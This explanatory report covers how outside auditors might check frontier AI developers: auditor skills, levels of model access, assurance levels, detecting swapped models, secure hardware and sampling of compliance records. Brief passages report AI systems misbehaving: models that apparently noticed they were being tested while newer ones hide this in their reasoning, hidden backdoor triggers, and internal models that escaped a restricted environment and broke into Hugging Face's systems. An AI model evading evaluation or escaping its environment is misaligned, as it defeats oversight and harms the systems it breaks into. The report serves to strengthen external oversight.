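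The obvious solution is a mixed team, and American accountants' licensing rules already require a team to have expertise in its subject. People agree less about what this expertise should be. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify them. Some also found that standards narrow the work in practice, presumably because clients are reluctant to pay for anything the standards don't list.

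Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks, so that someone could qualify to assess AI in finance without also qualifying for social media. This suits frontier auditing well, because sampling release records and attacking a safeguard require very different skills.

Accountants are organising fastest. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart published a joint paper on accountants' role in July 2025 (CPA Canada, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, 2025). In December 2026 the AICPA and CIMA, a related body for management accountants, appointed Amy Pawlicki to lead and coordinate their work on AI (O'Bannon, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*, 2026). Independent researchers are in a weaker position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards,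 tools and protections, and notes that people who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. If nothing changes, the profession could end up short of people who know how to test a model, even if many know how to run an audit.

Qualifications alone don't show whether an auditor is competent. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use to check their analysts. A test might give AI auditors company records with several approvals missing, or a safeguard with a known weakness, and measure whether they find the problem.

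## What the auditor is allowed to see

Even a skilled auditor can't find a missing approval in records the company withholds. Illinois law leaves it unclear whether an auditor may test an unreleased model, and voluntary assessors get whatever access they can negotiate. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap by sorting access by how far into the model outsiders can look, what information they get with that access, and how long they have.

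### The model, from the outside in

An auditor with an ordinary account can test the product that customers use, with its real filters and settings. That is the right thing to test for Northmoor's promise to refuse at least 99% of requests in a harmful class. The main obstacle is that usage limits may keep the sample small. Suppose the auditor sends 100 requests and passes the system if it answers no more than one. A system that refuses only 98% of such requests would pass about 40% of the time. With 1,000 requests and a limit of ten answers, it would pass about 1% of the time.

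A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered, so public access is a poor way to test a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. Public access also comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

To check claims about a model's abilities, the auditor needs special access before release. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't had the training that teaches a model to refuse, and can switch off the filters around it. The auditor can then estimate how much help a criminal might get if the safeguards failed. A high score is strong evidence of danger, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety, because a more skilled tester might have got more out of the model. In a few days, testers can do little beyond running the tests they already have. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but the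 safety lab Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text can show that a model had an answer but withheld it, where the score alone would suggest that it couldn't answer. But the text can leave things out. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified who was talking to them, and that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

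The developer can also show the auditor the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. The auditor can use the probabilities of the words in a dangerous answer to calculate how likely that answer is, even if the model produces it only once in 10,000 tries and the auditor might never see it by reading answers alone. Developers have reason to be careful with these numbers because outsiders can use them to infer the model's size and parts of its design.

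The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. An auditor who can work with them can look for signs of hidden behaviour inside the model, or retrain it slightly and see whether a dangerous ability comes back. An auditor with access to the training data can check, for example, whether the developer removed papers on pathogens as it claimed. The developer can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers, so the auditor doesn't need to take away a copy of the weights. None of this shows how the developer's staff use the model, or who decided that it was safe.

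### The argument that questions are not enough

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that "black-box" access, which means sending a model questions and reading its answers, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible question, and the method had proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Auditors who know little about how a developer built and tested a model also struggle to interpret its answers.

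Later experiments have supported the technical part of this argument. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite 2025 work in which researchers changed models' internal states or weights and uncovered harmful abilities that ordinary questioning had missed. Casper co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent assessment of the 2024 argument, but some of the experiments it cites came from other research groups.

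Events in 2026 widened the argument about access to include the company as well as the model. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain from this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The point about timing is still hard to dispute, because even full access to a model's weights just before release would have come too late.

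### Documents and people

To check whether Northmoor's officer signed the risk reviews, the auditor needs the company's records, probably including the messages around each review. Even full access to the model would not provide this evidence. Documents also help the auditor check claims about testing. If Northmoor reports that its safeguards survived an attack, the transcripts may show that its staff made only a weak attempt to break them.

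Companies have legal reasons to be reluctant to show auditors internal documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Capital One, which a US federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company might reasonably fear that a frank incident report will end up in a lawsuit once an auditor has seen it.

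Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily." He said an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. An engineer can identify the document that matters, and may mention that nobody follows the procedure it describes.

That advice is good for checking a process, but an interview can't measure a refusal rate. Staff may also keep quiet about problems, or describe a system as they believe it works. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend combining interviews with documents and direct use of the company's systems, so that the auditor can compare what people say with what happens. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without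 specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

Working in a company's offices doesn't guarantee this kind of access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

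In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. This rule would make such disputes easier to settle.

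### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after seeing very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell such audits apart. Each step up the scale requires more access and takes less on trust:

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
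| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company states | Questions to several versions of a model, with reasoning visible and filters off; some documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Some model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Months at least | $1 million or more |
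| AAL-3, high | That monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models and training data; any system, process or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Almost nothing about the company | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

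Brundage and colleagues think that any audit of frontier AI should reach at least AAL-1, and that the leading developers should soon move to AAL-2, which they expected to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, both with heavy investment, but they were very unsure about both dates and all the costs.

To check Northmoor's signed reviews, an AAL-1 auditor would read the policy, ask the officer about it and largely believe the answer, while an AAL-2 auditor would examine the decision records for a sample of releases. Either auditor could easily miss another model that Northmoor had trained in secret. Only the top two levels are designed to catch a company that lies, and neither was feasible when the scale was published. Anyone reading an audit report today has to assume that the company was basically honest.

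Few auditors, if any, seem to label their own reports with a level yet. Most published comment on the scale is descriptive, such as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the institute Brundage founded to promote auditing. Buck complains that *Frontier AI Auditing* treats two skills as one: weighing a company's evidence and producing new evidence. The criticism also applies to the scale, since every level calls for both.

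The levels' names are another weakness, because an accountant's "limited assurance" describes how much work supports a particular conclusion, while an AAL also rises with how much of the company the auditor examines. METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in length and in the use of internal data and interviews, but METR investigated one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. A thorough audit of a narrow claim has no obvious place on the scale. Brundage and colleagues also concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

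Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use confusingly similar labels, AL1 to AL3, for access to a model and information about it. AL1 lets auditors only query the model and gives them minimal information about it, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, for a release that is much more capable. AL3 gives full access, for when the release decision depends on the result. They match these levels to three phrases in the Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

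### Is the tested model the one in use?

If an auditor confirms the 99% refusal rate on a model that Northmoor supplies for the audit, the result is of little use to customers who get a different model. Northmoor might swap models to save money, or it might just as easily release a slightly later version than the one it sent to the auditor.

Some resellers deliberately swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found substitution widespread among those it checked. One service charged the full official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small and much cheaper model. A frontier developer has more to lose than an anonymous reseller, but an auditor would use much the same methods to check either.

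#### File fingerprints

The simplest method is to fingerprint the file that contains the model's weights. A hash function turns the file into a short string of characters, which will almost certainly be different if anyone changes even one weight. The auditor records the string for the tested model and later compares it with the string for the model in use.

But somebody has to calculate the second string on the company's servers, and if the company does it, the auditor is trusting the company again. The method can also flag changes that barely matter and miss ones that matter more. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. This changes the fingerprint completely, even if the model behaves almost identically. A change to the filters or to the standing instructions the model receives could matter much more, but wouldn't affect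 the fingerprint of the weights.

#### Comparing answers

An auditor without access to the servers can collect answers from the tested model and from the public product, then use statistics to judge whether both sets came from the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several versions of this method. Programs trained to recognise a model's style were right only about half the time when distinguishing a model from its quantized copy, which is no better than guessing. A more formal test, which compared the overall patterns of words in the two sets, also did no better than chance when the quantized copy supplied only a fifth of the answers. Comparing word probabilities worked better, but many services don't reveal them.

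A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model, or train the substitute to imitate the original. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that researchers have already trained substitutes to do this.

*API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results in detecting partial swaps. Its method sends 200 requests for less than 16 cents and looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. Among 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. This doesn't overturn the 2025 results, because a different model is easier to spot than a quantized copy. The auditor also has to run the claimed model to score the answers. This is easy with the openly available models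 in the experiment, but the auditor would need the developer's help with a secret one.

False accusations are a serious problem for all these methods. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on an honest service that ran one model in nine legitimate configurations. Every method wrongly accused the service in at least one configuration, and three did so every time the provider had switched off the model's reasoning mode. In a related experiment using the paper's own measurements, four times as much testing raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%, because a larger sample makes even harmless differences easier to detect.

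CertClaim addresses this by listing the permitted configurations in advance and collecting sample answers from each. The auditor rejects the company's claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. This kept false accusations within the intended 5% limit in all 18 experimental settings and separated genuine models from substitutes almost perfectly on average.

For a closed model, though, the sample answers in CertClaim come from the developer's own service, so checking against them can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. An auditor of Northmoor could avoid this problem by collecting the samples from the model during the audit, then checking the public product against them every few weeks. The list of permitted configurations would also be useful because Northmoor would have to say in advance which changes it considers too small to need a new test.

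### Tests in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an area called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the computer can't read or alter. The chip also signs a record of which program it loaded, using a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider can check the signature instead of taking the computer owner's word for which program was loaded.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built an audit on this idea in *Attestable Audits*. It works in four steps:

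1. The developer encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send them to the sealed area.
2. The sealed area decrypts both, takes their fingerprints and runs the test.
3. It issues a signed record that ties the result to those fingerprints, and a public log stores the record.
4. When customers later use the model in another sealed area, they get a signed record showing that their answer came from the model with that result.

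The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model to pass them. The method also handles quantization, because the sealed area can make the smaller copy itself and sign a record identifying the original.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips that AI normally uses, and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside the sealed area. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues also had to quantize the model to make it fit, which probably accounts for part of its lower score on a general knowledge test, 51.4% against 58.9%.

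Newer graphics chips have sealed areas of their own, and these are much faster. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output on a busy chip running a small model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a loss of under 7% for a model of the same size and almost none for a larger one. Speed is therefore no longer the main objection, but scale may still be one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that existing sealed areas could not spread a job over several graphics chips, as the largest models require, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would allow it.

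Companies already sell a version of this. Microsoft's cloud service publishes a policy that customers can verify, listing the model, software and standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Including the instructions is an improvement on a fingerprint of the weights alone. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a similar design in which the weights stay secret but the software that runs them is public, so outsiders can trust the fingerprint after checking that the software takes it correctly. Frontier developers have only experimented so far. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried using secure chips for evaluations that keep each side's secrets from the other, but Brundage and colleagues report that these trials used only small systems that were not in production.

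The sources disagree about how well the hardware resists physical tampering. Schnabl and colleagues count on memory encryption to prevent it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that the designs protect against software attacks and that users must assess the machine's surroundings separately. This matters in an audit because the developer may own the building that houses the machine. Running the test in a neutral data centre would be safer.

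Even a perfect signed record proves only that a particular test gave a particular result on a particular model. If Northmoor's auditor chose easy questions, the 99% score would be worthless even though it was recorded accurately.

### What confidentiality costs the reader

Most of an audit can't run inside a sealed chip, because people have to read documents and talk to staff. Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some of this material from the public. Malicious people could use some of it, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Everyone is safer if malicious people can't get the material they could use, but withholding the commercially sensitive material mainly protects Anthropic.

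A company can keep its material on site and bring the auditor to it. In US patent cases, for example, experts may read the other side's source code only on that side's secured computers. They take no copies away, and the other side logs every inspection. An AI company can similarly require auditors to use its laptops, work in a locked room or accept an escort. This often gets the auditor deeper access than the company would allow over the internet. But a second auditor can't recheck the evidence unless the company agrees, so readers depend heavily on the first auditor's judgement.

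Limits on notes are worse. Illinois lets a company ban note-taking altogether, and an auditor working from memory may get a figure wrong or be unable to defend a finding that the company disputes. An auditor without notes would also struggle to comply with California's ten-year record-keeping rule for covered audits. The company's lawyers could review the notes instead, but that could reveal what the auditor has noticed before the report is ready. Leaving the notes with a neutral third party would be better, because they would still exist if someone challenged the report.

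The auditor can also let only a few team members see the most sensitive material, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The person who signs the conclusion may then rely on evidence they haven't seen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. That might work for counting log entries, but for anything subtler, readers would be trusting an AI model's summary, and the model may well have been made by the company under audit.

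Finally, the company may redact the report, as Anthropic did with most of METR's key evidence on the pace of its research. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game" on safety. That seems too harsh, since some details of safeguards should stay secret. The law professor Lilian Edwards objected more persuasively that decisions about redaction will be political and commercial, not technical. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would limit redaction to narrow categories and have the evaluator state whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

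Readers can cope with missing evidence much better if they know it's missing. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to disclose what access they had and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count this against it, as financial auditors do. This may be difficult for auditors who want the company to hire them again.

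## Checking that a company follows its own policy

An auditor who can read a company's records can check whether its staff do what its policy requires. Northmoor's first promise, that a named officer signs a risk review before every release, is well suited to this kind of check. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) use the term "compliance review" for an outsider's check of a developer against its own framework. By May 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues leave the much harder question of whether a framework is adequate to other work.

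### From a promise to a test

The auditor first has to decide what would count as breaking the promise. A usable version for Northmoor might be: "Before anyone outside the development team can use a new model, a new version or a changed safeguard, the chief risk officer or a deputy named in advance signs a review of it." This wording makes clear that the promise covers models that only Northmoor's staff use, and that the deputy can sign when the officer is away. The auditor and Northmoor should agree on the wording before anyone opens the files, because afterwards both will know which reading would let Northmoor pass.

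Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to check whether a company follows its whole framework. The cheapest is to grade the company against the framework's own wording. Outsiders can easily follow the results, but two reviewers may interpret the same sentence differently.

Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can break each commitment into controls, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them. The paper gives the example of a commitment to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls include a threat review every quarter and a meeting after each release. These are easy to check, but a company could hold every meeting and still have an outdated safety case. A company that draws up its own controls can also choose ones that are easy to meet.

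The third way is to grade each process on a maturity scale, usually with five levels and a pass mark at the third. A company that has committed to forecasting when its models will reach danger thresholds gets the lowest grade if it makes few or no forecasts. To reach the third level, it must forecast consistently and use the results in its decisions. Grading suits promises about how well people do something, but a yes-or-no control is enough for Northmoor's signatures.

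### Design, existence and operation

*AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets out a method for testing a company's controls over financial reporting. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Most of the steps in the standard can also be used for AI, though it wasn't written for that purpose.

The auditor first asks whether the control's design would achieve its purpose if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. Northmoor's officer needs to receive the review early enough to object, and needs the power to stop the release. The design is strong if the release software blocks the launch of any model without a recorded signature, but if the software only sends the officer a reminder, the control depends on people remembering it even when they are busiest.

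Next the auditor checks that the control exists in practice, usually through a walkthrough. The auditor picks one recent release and follows it from the first request to the launch, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking them what they do at each step. Staff sometimes reveal that they follow a different procedure from the written one.

One successful walkthrough shows little about the other releases, so the auditor then tests whether the control operated as designed. The PCAOB ranks the evidence for this from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again. Asking alone is never enough. At Northmoor, the auditor could interview the officer, watch a signing, inspect the signed reviews, and have a specialist repeat a few of the reviews using the same material. Cooley describes the Illinois law as a move from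 documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended, which takes more than reading the policy and interviewing its owner.

Homewood and colleagues outline a "minimalist" and a "comprehensive" version of a compliance review. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads high-level material such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the public learns only that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, the firm works with specialists, examines system logs and tests, and publishes a summary, and the company delays certain work until it complies in the most important areas. A company could truthfully announce either as a third-party review of its safety framework.

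The outside auditor may also use the work of the company's internal auditors if they are competent and objective enough, but should do more of the testing itself where the risk is higher. Internal audit has received less attention than outside evaluation, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). It could be useful at a frontier developer because internal auditors are there all year.

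### A report on one date or over a period

A clean report means much less if it covers only one day. Suppose Northmoor released models without signatures from January to September, then installed the software lock in October. On 31 December the control is well designed and working, so an auditor could give a clean opinion as of that date. For such an opinion, the PCAOB doesn't require the auditor to test a control that the company has replaced, as long as the new one has run long enough to test.

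A report covering only the year-end is reasonable for an investor who wants to know whether a company's controls are sound at that date, but less so for someone using a model that Northmoor released in June without a review. A report covering the whole year would have to include the nine bad months. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a period, so readers of the first reports should check the dates covered before reading the conclusion.

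A report that covers a set period also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a frontier developer can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. Auditors would periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance in depth, and would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. If Northmoor removed the software lock, the finding that the lock works should lapse, even if the next annual audit is ten months away.

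### How many cases to check

An auditor who works from a sample needs to know how much a clean one proves. If staff skip a control in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly drawn cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The deviation rate is the share of cases in which staff didn't follow the control. If an auditor checks a random sample of *n* cases and finds no deviations, the 95% upper bound on that rate is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample with no deviations would turn up less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

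| Random cases checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate | Deviations that could remain among 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 1,130 |
| 59 | 5.0% | about 500 |
| 149 | 2.0% | about 200 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 100 |

The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives a similar figure. In its example, where the auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, a sample of 60 cases is enough if it contains no deviations, but not if it contains two or more. A single deviation in 60 raises the upper bound on the deviation rate to about 7.7%.

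The tolerable rate is a matter of judgement. PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when there is other evidence. These figures come from financial auditing, where a payment made without approval may still be proper. They could be far too high for a frontier developer. If Northmoor fails to check one in twenty requests for access to its model weights, a thief could steal the weights through a single unchecked request.

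Northmoor made only forty releases in the year, so the auditor should examine all of them rather than a sample. One had no signature. An auditor who drew 25 at random would miss it 37.5% of the time, and it might be the flagship. Reading the other fifteen reviews would take a few more days at most.

Suppose Northmoor's staff must review the alerts from its misuse monitoring every day. If the auditor checks 25 random days and finds no gaps, staff could still have missed about 40 days in the year. If the auditor checks 59 days and finds no gaps, they could have missed about 17. Missed days also tend to cluster, for example when everyone is busy with a launch, and a random sample of 59 days has about a 29% chance of including no day from a particular week. It would be sensible for the auditor to check the weeks around major launches separately and sample the rest of the year.

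These calculations are valid only if Northmoor doesn't choose the sample. The auditor also has to decide how to count cases with missing records. Under PCAOB standards, auditors ordinarily count a case they can't test as a deviation. This is a good rule for AI companies too, because otherwise a company could improve its results by losing the records of its worst cases.

### Releases that aren't on the list

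An auditor who checks all forty releases on Northmoor's list won't find a forty-first that the company left off. Auditors of ordinary companies have the same problem with unrecorded sales, and the PCAOB suggests starting from records that would reflect those sales, such as shipping documents. At Northmoor, the equivalent would be the deployment logs, the list of models that customers can use, or the bills for computing power.

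To find a release without a review, the auditor has to start with the releases and look for the signed review of each one. An auditor who starts with the reviews may match every one to a release and still miss the releases that had no review. Models that only Northmoor's researchers use are the hardest to find, because there may be no announcement and no customers to notice them. The auditor should also take the time of each signature from a system that staff can't edit, since anyone can type an earlier date on a document.

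Interviews may help, but Homewood and colleagues note that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or want to protect their pay. A successful launch can raise the value of everyone's shares, so a whole team may have the same reason to say nothing. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. They also suggest that companies explain which disclosures their confidentiality agreements allow, which would be cheap and quick.

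### What a signature proves

A signature doesn't prove that the officer read the review. If the officer signed a 200-page review four minutes after receiving it, the auditor can reasonably infer that the officer didn't read it properly. Comments, follow-up questions and rejected drafts would suggest a careful reading. An officer who has never rejected anything is harder to judge, because the teams may have learned what the officer expects and fixed the problems beforehand.

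Having a specialist repeat the officer's review is better evidence, but if the two agree, that shows only that the file supports the decision. If the team left its most worrying test result out of the file, both could be wrong. A company can also follow its procedure and still reach a poorly supported conclusion, as METR found with Anthropic's staff survey.

A good process doesn't guarantee a safe model. Kim and colleagues rely on the widely held view that process shapes results, but they don't try to establish a causal link in their assurance method, which they say would take long-term studies across several fields. They treat process and outcomes as incomplete signals and recommend examining both.

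### Wording that an auditor can and can't check

Real frameworks include some promises that an auditor could find broken and others that are impossible to break. The examples below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Company | Commitment | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
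| Anthropic | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Compare the publication dates |
| Anthropic | Share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Check who received it |
| Anthropic | "Strive" to avoid weakening safety goals just because it can't meet them | Look for signs of effort, with no clear point of failure |
| OpenAI | Assess the framework at least every 12 months | Confirm that the assessment took place |
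| OpenAI | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Compare versions and dates, after settling what "material" means |
| OpenAI | "May solicit" input from outside experts | Nothing, since OpenAI would comply by asking nobody |
| OpenAI | Not deploy a model while its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Check for a documented decision, but not whether the level was right |

OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so the last commitment in the table is hard to audit, though it sounds the firmest. An auditor could probably find a breach only if OpenAI's staff had recorded that the risk was too high and the company had released the model anyway.

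Anthropic also commits to keep its practice in line with the safeguards it describes in its risk reports, or to track and report any noteworthy change. This promise is easier to keep than it looks, because an auditor could fault Anthropic for an unreported change but not for a reported one, even if it made the safeguard weaker. Anthropic adds that it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. The flexibility is useful when attackers keep finding new methods, but it means that the part of the commitment an auditor can check is the promise to disclose changes.

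Whether a firm duty applies sometimes depends on the company's own judgement. Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps oversee the company) decide whether the redactions are significant. The auditor therefore needs to examine the cases where Anthropic decided that the duty didn't apply, as well as those where it decided that the duty applied.

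Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the company's original policy, said it produced "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A precise and demanding commitment is easy to audit, but it gives everyone at the company a reason to hope that the conditions that trigger it aren't met.

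Vague wording is easier to fix. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with commitments that state when they apply. "We may consult outside experts" could become "We consult two outside experts whenever a model scores within 10% of a threshold". They also suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to test, and warn that reviews could otherwise become box-ticking exercises for promises that almost any behaviour would satisfy. The law could also help. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ziosi co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says that one of California's early choices in implementing SB 53 is how detailed frameworks should be.

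### Rewriting the policy before the audit

A company that is about to fail an audit of its policy can change the policy. Frontier developers revise their frameworks so often that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a revision was made in good faith or to avoid failing an audit. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Some of the changes increased oversight. On 29 April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the February rewrite weakened a central commitment. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to reduce its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally.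 It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

That argument may be right, but people had relied on the old commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, wrote that the change broke promises on which many had based important decisions. An auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct in August with the July policy would have had no reason to mention this. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, says that within two years all three leading developers either retreated from safety promises or "worked around" them. ARI is campaigning for federal rules, and "worked around" could cover many kinds of behaviour.

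An auditor can deal with most of this by judging each release against the version of the policy in force that day. The report could also list the changes made during the period and state whether the company would have complied with the earlier version. Readers would then find out if Northmoor dropped the signature requirement in November after missing it in October. This would take very little extra work, because the auditor needs the old versions anyway.

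Anthropic commits to publishing each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, with a list of the changes. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons, so it could release a model under new rules before outsiders know about them.

### Compliance with a weak policy

The most serious limit is that checking compliance doesn't show whether the policy is any good, even if the records are complete, the wording is precise and the policy never changes. A rival of Northmoor might promise only that an officer will receive an email about each release. If the rival sends every email, it gets a clean report, while Northmoor, which signed 39 careful reviews and missed one, gets a report with a deviation. A reader who compared the two reports would prefer the company with the worse policy. Both companies would probably pass the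 Illinois test of whether a company has "substantially complied".

Financial auditors have two protections against this. First, the company doesn't choose the purpose of its controls, which have to prevent or detect material errors in the accounts. A weakness in the controls can be material even if no error has happened yet. Second, US auditors combine their audit of the controls with an audit of the accounts. A frontier developer may write both the control and its aim, and a compliance review doesn't require anyone to test the model.

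Anthropic commits to a third-party review of its main procedural commitments about once a year, and says the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External reviews of its risk reports are supposed to address the quality of its reasoning, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI considers the adequacy of its framework in its own yearly assessment.

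Someone other than the company could set the minimum. ARI (2026) proposes federal standards for an adequate framework, with independent auditors checking whether each developer meets them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants states beyond Illinois to set substantive standards for frameworks. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against regulations and the industry's best practices as well as its own policy. Auditors could start doing that now, and it would at least expose Northmoor's rival, but it wouldn't help much if the whole industry's practice was poor.

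Anthropic, itself a developer, writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. That job would be very different from checking that a company's required approvals were signed, and the third parties would need a much stronger mandate than a contract with the company.

### Why process checks are still worth doing

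Large organisations fairly often break their own commitments, and a process check is a cheap way to find out when they have. An auditor can usually establish whether a required signature is missing, even if people disagree about whether it matters, and can do so without solving the scientific problems that make AI risk hard to measure.

Audits may also change how employees behave. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. They also note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior management. Reviewers can then inform the board, which may know little about whether the company follows its framework. Some developers consider rivals' releases when deciding how much risk to accept, so a credible report that a rival is keeping its promises could reduce the pressure to rush.

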